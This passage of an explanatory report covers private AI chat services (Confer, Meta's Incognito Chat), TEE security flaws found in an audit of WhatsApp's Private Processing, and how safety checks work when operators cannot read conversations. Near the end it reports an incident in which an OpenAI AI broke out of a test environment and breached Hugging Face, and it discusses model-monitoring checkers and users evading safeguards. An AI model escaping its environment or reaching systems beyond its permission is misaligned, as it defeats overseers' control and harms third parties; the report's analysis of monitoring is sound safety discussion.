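The best evidence about how such systems fail in practice comes from an audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarizes encrypted messages inside TEEs on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. (*The Day the Provider* describes Meta's Incognito Chat as running on the same hardware.) Meta, which owns WhatsApp and built the service, hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine it before launch, and the results became public in April 2026.

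Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. In one case, the system loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken the measurement, so a malicious employee could have used the file to load a program that copied every message without changing the measurement. In another, the measurement did not include the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has, so a hostile hypervisor could have invented a device with access to the protected memory.

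WhatsApp also made mistakes in checking the quotes. The app trusted the AMD firmware's report of its own security updates, although compromised firmware could falsify it. The quotes also contained nothing unique to each connection, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once and copied its keys could have reused an old quote on a fake server indefinitely. Matching the key in the quote to the key in the handshake, as Confer's browser code does, would not stop this attack by itself, because the attacker would have the right private key.

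Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI if developers get the details right, and that other teams are likely to repeat these mistakes.

The audit is partly reassuring for Confer, because none of the serious findings was a flaw in the basic idea and Meta could repair them. But Meta's system still had eight serious holes when the auditors arrived, even though Meta has far more engineers than Marlinspike does. Confer apparently leaves the model's weights out of its measurement, which is the same kind of oversight as the one with WhatsApp's configuration file, though with milder consequences. Users would learn more from an equally thorough audit of Confer than from any argument about what counts as an "end" in end-to-end encryption.

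### Doing without a sealed server

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the user then decrypts the answer. But it is slow. *OpenPcc* cites a system called THOR that produces about 0.2 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 300-token reply, or a couple of paragraphs, would take 25 minutes. Multi-party computation instead splits the data among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. It is also slow, and users have to trust the servers' operators not to combine their pieces.

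The other option is to run an open-weight model on one's own computer. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union about WhatsApp's system, recommends this and calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against a company as powerful as Meta. A local model protects privacy from an AI company very well because the prompt never leaves the machine. Someone with a powerful graphics card and the patience to set it up is probably better off with a local model than with Confer for sensitive questions. But most people have only a phone or an ordinary laptop, which can run only much smaller models than a data center can.

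## Bringing private AI to ordinary users

People who can't run a good model at home will use a private service only if it is about as useful as the chatbot they already have. Marlinspike chose passkeys so that logging in would feel familiar to them, but they will also compare Confer's price and answers with those of their current chatbot.

### What Confer offers

Confer started as a website and had an iPhone app by May 2026. Its App Store listing advertises file attachments, photos, folders with custom instructions and a "persistent memory that learns about you". Users can also import their old ChatGPT conversations, according to *Confer is an AI chatbot with end-to-end encryption* (Johannsen, 2026). Confer encrypts its memory so that only the user can read it, whereas an ordinary chatbot's memory gives its operator a running profile of the user.

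Web search is harder to keep private. A Privacy Guides forum member who was not a developer looked through Confer's code and thought that a company called Tavily supplied the search results. If so, search terms leave the sealed machine, and a search for a rare disease can reveal as much as the chat that prompted it. Tavily would presumably see that the search came from Confer, but not the user's name.

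Sources disagree on the limits of Confer's free plan. The plan page that another forum member copied listed 20 messages a day and five active chats, as did Dataconomy (2026) on 20 January. Six days later, Johannsen reported a limit of 25 messages, with five chats and two folders. Confer may have been adjusting the message limit, but more sources give 20, including Rebel Tech Alliance's *So, you want to use AI privately*, which adds that users can delete an old chat to make room for a new one.

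The paid plan cost $34.99 a month at launch, after a two-day trial, and offered unlimited messages and more advanced models. The App Store listing mentions in-app purchases but no price, so the current terms may differ. Dataconomy called the subscription significantly more expensive than ChatGPT Plus. Other private services also cost less. Rebel Tech Alliance lists Maple, which also uses TEEs, at $20 a month and Lumo, from the Swiss email company Proton, at £10.39. Confer has no advertisers to help pay for its GPUs, and people only mildly worried about privacy probably won't pay extra every month.

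### How good the models are

Confer runs open-weight models because the companies with the strongest proprietary models don't release their weights. Confer has not said which models it uses, and heise online could only guess at Llama, Gemma or Mistral. Freedom of the Press Foundation warned that the free model may decline to answer questions that China censors, which suggests a Chinese model. It also noted that subscribers could choose other models.

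Johannsen reported a figure of 250,000 tokens and knowledge up to July 2025. The 250,000 tokens are almost certainly the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, and would hold a couple of novels. He took the figure for the amount of training data and thought it small. Confer could clear up such confusion by naming its models. Not naming them is odd for a service that invites users to verify so much else, and its measurement apparently leaves out the model weights too.

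Marlinspike has acknowledged that some users missed the abilities of proprietary models. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese labs, were some months behind the best proprietary ones. Someone who wants help wording a complaint to a landlord would hardly notice that gap, but it would be more noticeable to a programmer who leaves an agent to work alone for hours.

A private service can fall further behind than that if it runs smaller or older models. The software engineer who compared services for Rebel Tech Alliance thought Lumo's answers resembled ChatGPT's from two years earlier and found Maple's obviously worse than ChatGPT's. The engineer liked Confer's dense answers and thought it the most promising, but noted that it lacked some abilities of frontier models. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that Confer's models were good enough for everyday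 use and that its price was the bigger obstacle.

### The agreement with Meta

In March 2026 Marlinspike announced a way around both problems, which was to help Meta build Confer's privacy technology into Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Meta's other apps. Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes the announcement, in which Marlinspike recalled bringing Signal's encryption to WhatsApp ten years earlier and promised to "do the same thing again, for AI chat". Confer would remain an independent company, while its technology would "underpin" Meta AI and later form part of the foundation for Meta's other AI products.

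Marlinspike wrote that this would combine the most private AI chat technology with the most capable models, but Meta's models are not the strongest available. The passages Muffett quotes don't include a date or specify whether private chat would be the default, what Meta would adopt from Confer, or whether Meta would publish its code as Confer does.

The default matters most. WhatsApp's users got encrypted messages by updating an app they already had, and few of them would have gone looking for a setting. Instagram, by contrast, made encryption optional. Christakis and Swire (2026) recount in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that Meta introduced end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages in 2021 and withdrew it on 8 May 2026, saying that very few people had turned it on. Some outside analysts suspected that the real reason was pressure from police and child-safety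 groups.

Either explanation should worry anyone relying on Meta for privacy. Meta can remove a feature that few people use or that governments dislike, and most of its income comes from advertising. WhatsApp is a mixed precedent because it adopted Signal's encryption for messages but not its practice of collecting almost no other data about users.

Still, Marlinspike was probably right to make the agreement. Confer's own users lose nothing by it as long as the company stays independent, and at $35 a month Confer was unlikely to reach as many people as WhatsApp. A private assistant with Meta's flaws would be a large improvement for people who now type their medical worries into a chatbot whose operator can read them. But if Meta makes private chat an optional mode that few people open, the agreement will achieve much less than the one in 2016.

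### Meta's Incognito Chat

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app for conversations that Meta says even it can't read. It runs on Private Processing, WhatsApp's existing TEE system. As with Confer, the user's device checks the TEE before sending an encrypted request, but the request also passes through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can identify the user but can't read the request, while Meta receives the request without the user's identity. Inside the TEE, Meta's Muse Spark model writes a reply, and the system then wipes the data from memory.

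Incognito Chat handles only text. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases its context. In August, Meta's launch page still said the feature would roll out over the coming months.

Accounts of the launch don't show that Incognito Chat uses Confer's technology. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* credits Private Processing and doesn't mention Confer. TechRepublic and The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* don't mention Confer either. Meta had published the design of Private Processing in April 2025, eight months before Marlinspike announced Confer, so at least the foundation was Meta's own. Marlinspike may have advised on the later work, or he may not have contributed yet.

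The Next Web calls Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some requests from Apple's assistant features, the closest existing equivalent to Confer. Proton's Lumo encrypts saved chats with keys that the user holds, and Keenable's *99 private AI chat products, but privacy comes in four different architectures* (2026) reports that Lumo keeps no logs on its servers. But Proton runs the models itself, apparently without a TEE, so users have to trust Proton while a model is answering.

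| Service | Who can read prompts | Where chat history is | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confer | By design, only the software in the TEE | On Confer's servers, encrypted with the user's keys | The published code, and whether the TEE is running it |
| Incognito Chat | By design, only the software in Meta's TEE | Nowhere, once the session ends | The TEE's software, through attestation and public logs; two outside audits covered the underlying system |
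| Lumo | Proton's servers, while the model answers | In storage that only the user's devices can decrypt | Not the promise to keep no logs, which rests on Proton's word |
| Private Cloud Compute | By design, only the software on Apple's sealed servers | Not on those servers, which discard each request | Published software images, which outsiders cannot rebuild from source |

Outsiders may not have been able to check Meta's claims about Private Processing as promised. TechRepublic reports that in May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public logs meant to show what software Private Processing runs. Thirty had never moved past their first entry period, and the other ten had not started. That doesn't mean Meta could read anyone's chats. One of the two audits, by the security company NCC Group, also found that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not pooling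 what they know.

Christakis and Swire write that Incognito Chat users give up their conversation history in exchange for confidentiality. That is a serious loss for someone preparing a legal case or managing a long illness, who would have to explain everything again each time. Confer avoids this by storing the history under the user's root key. Meta could do something similar, and that may be the most useful idea it could take from Confer. But one advantage of keeping no history is that a thief who steals the user's passkey finds no old chats to open.

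### When nobody can review a conversation

Muffett predicted that Marlinspike's agreement would cause "a safety regulatory meltdown". On an ordinary service, automated classifiers scan conversations for signs of danger and pass some to human reviewers, who may suspend an account or alert the police. A company can't do any of this in the usual way without access to the plaintext.

The App Store lists Confer as suitable for ages 13 and up. Suppose a teenager tells an assistant night after night that they want to die, and the model stops urging them to get help as the conversation grows longer. An ordinary operator might notice and step in. If it did not, the family could later demand the logs, and a court could establish what the model had said. Confer's operator would never know the conversation had taken place.

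The conversation might still exist, encrypted, in the teenager's account. Parents or police who could unlock the phone might be able to read it, unless the teenager had deleted it. Incognito Chat would normally leave no conversation for them to find.

Violence toward others raises the same problem. Christakis and Swire expect police to cite the killings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, and a case in Strasbourg that April, in which conversations with chatbots became evidence. OpenAI has reported some dangerous users to the authorities, but it did not report the user in the Tumbler Ridge case, and victims' families have sued. Critics of sealed services can say that OpenAI at least had the chance to act, while defenders can answer that reading everyone's chats did not prevent the killings. One failure doesn't show how often monitoring works, and the public rarely hears about attacks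 it prevented.

Several lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known, and an operator that can't read chats knows very little. Christakis and Swire point out that this reduces the operator's legal exposure, while a company that monitors chats carefully collects evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. They suggest holding companies responsible for how they design the model's refusals and safety checks, since nobody can later review individual conversations on a private service.

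Signal faces a milder version of this objection because its servers carry messages between people, whereas an AI company's own product writes half of each conversation. If the model gives someone dangerous instructions, the company has produced something harmful that it can't inspect. It also can't easily learn from the failure. Users can report bad answers, but someone who wanted the dangerous instructions is unlikely to report them.

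A sealed service can still refuse requests. Meta trains its model to turn down some of them and runs separate classifiers inside the TEE, which can block a reply without alerting anyone at Meta. The system can also direct a suicidal user to help, or temporarily stop answering someone who keeps trying to get around the safeguards. These checks miss ambiguous requests, new tricks and requests built up slowly over many messages. Classifiers on ordinary services miss them too, but human reviewers there may catch some of them.

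Police have other evidence, including location records, device data and cloud backups. It helps most after a crime, once they have a suspect, and is less useful for spotting someone who has confided a plan only to a chatbot.

### Marlinspike's answer

Marlinspike discussed misuse with Cowen in an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded on 10 October 2026 and published on 25 November. As Constantin reports, Marlinspike said AI companies now rate their users' activity for "badness" and have people look at the worst of it. He called the result "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history".

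Marlinspike would direct the monitoring at the models. AI companies would train narrow models that each recognize one kind of bad behavior, and use them to check a general model for it. Cowen brought up an incident in which OpenAI's AI broke out of a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, and asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts. Marlinspike said it does.

Automated checkers are a good answer when the model itself is at fault. A narrow checker could test whether a model starts to encourage suicide in long conversations with suicidal users, and the company could run thousands of invented conversations before release without reading a real one. A checker could also run inside the TEE and stop a bad reply as the model writes it.

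Watching the model instead of the user works less well when the user intends harm. If they ask for something plainly dangerous, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, a checker on the model's output can block the answer, but it has to read the conversation to do so. In practice, the difference between watching the model and watching the user then depends on what the checker does with what it reads. If it only blocks replies, nobody learns what the user said, but if it alerts the operator, it brings back the surveillance that Marlinspike objects to.

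A man might tell the assistant that he hates his former colleagues and means to kill them, then ask when their office opens and how to get there by bus. The model could urge him to seek help and refuse to discuss the office, as it should, and a checker looking for faults in the model would find none. But the man could still get the opening hours from a search engine, and nobody would have warned his colleagues. His statements about himself revealed the danger, and Marlinspike's approach deliberately keeps those private.

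His proposal therefore doesn't replace monitoring dangerous users. To defend a service like Confer, he also has to argue that society should accept missing some of them to avoid watching everyone else. He seems willing to argue this, since according to the summary of the Cowen interview, he thinks law enforcement should stay "deliberately imperfect". Signal is based on the same judgment, and people who accept it for private messages have some reason to accept it for a chatbot that mostly takes in what users tell it.

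The judgment is harder to defend when the assistant can give someone abilities they did not have. This is less of a problem for Confer because it relies on open-weight models. A determined attacker could download a similar model and run it without safeguards, so reading Confer's chats would prevent relatively little. That reasoning would not apply to a proprietary Meta model that people can use only through Meta's service. If Marlinspike succeeds in bringing private chat to the most capable models, much more will depend on the checks inside the TEE.
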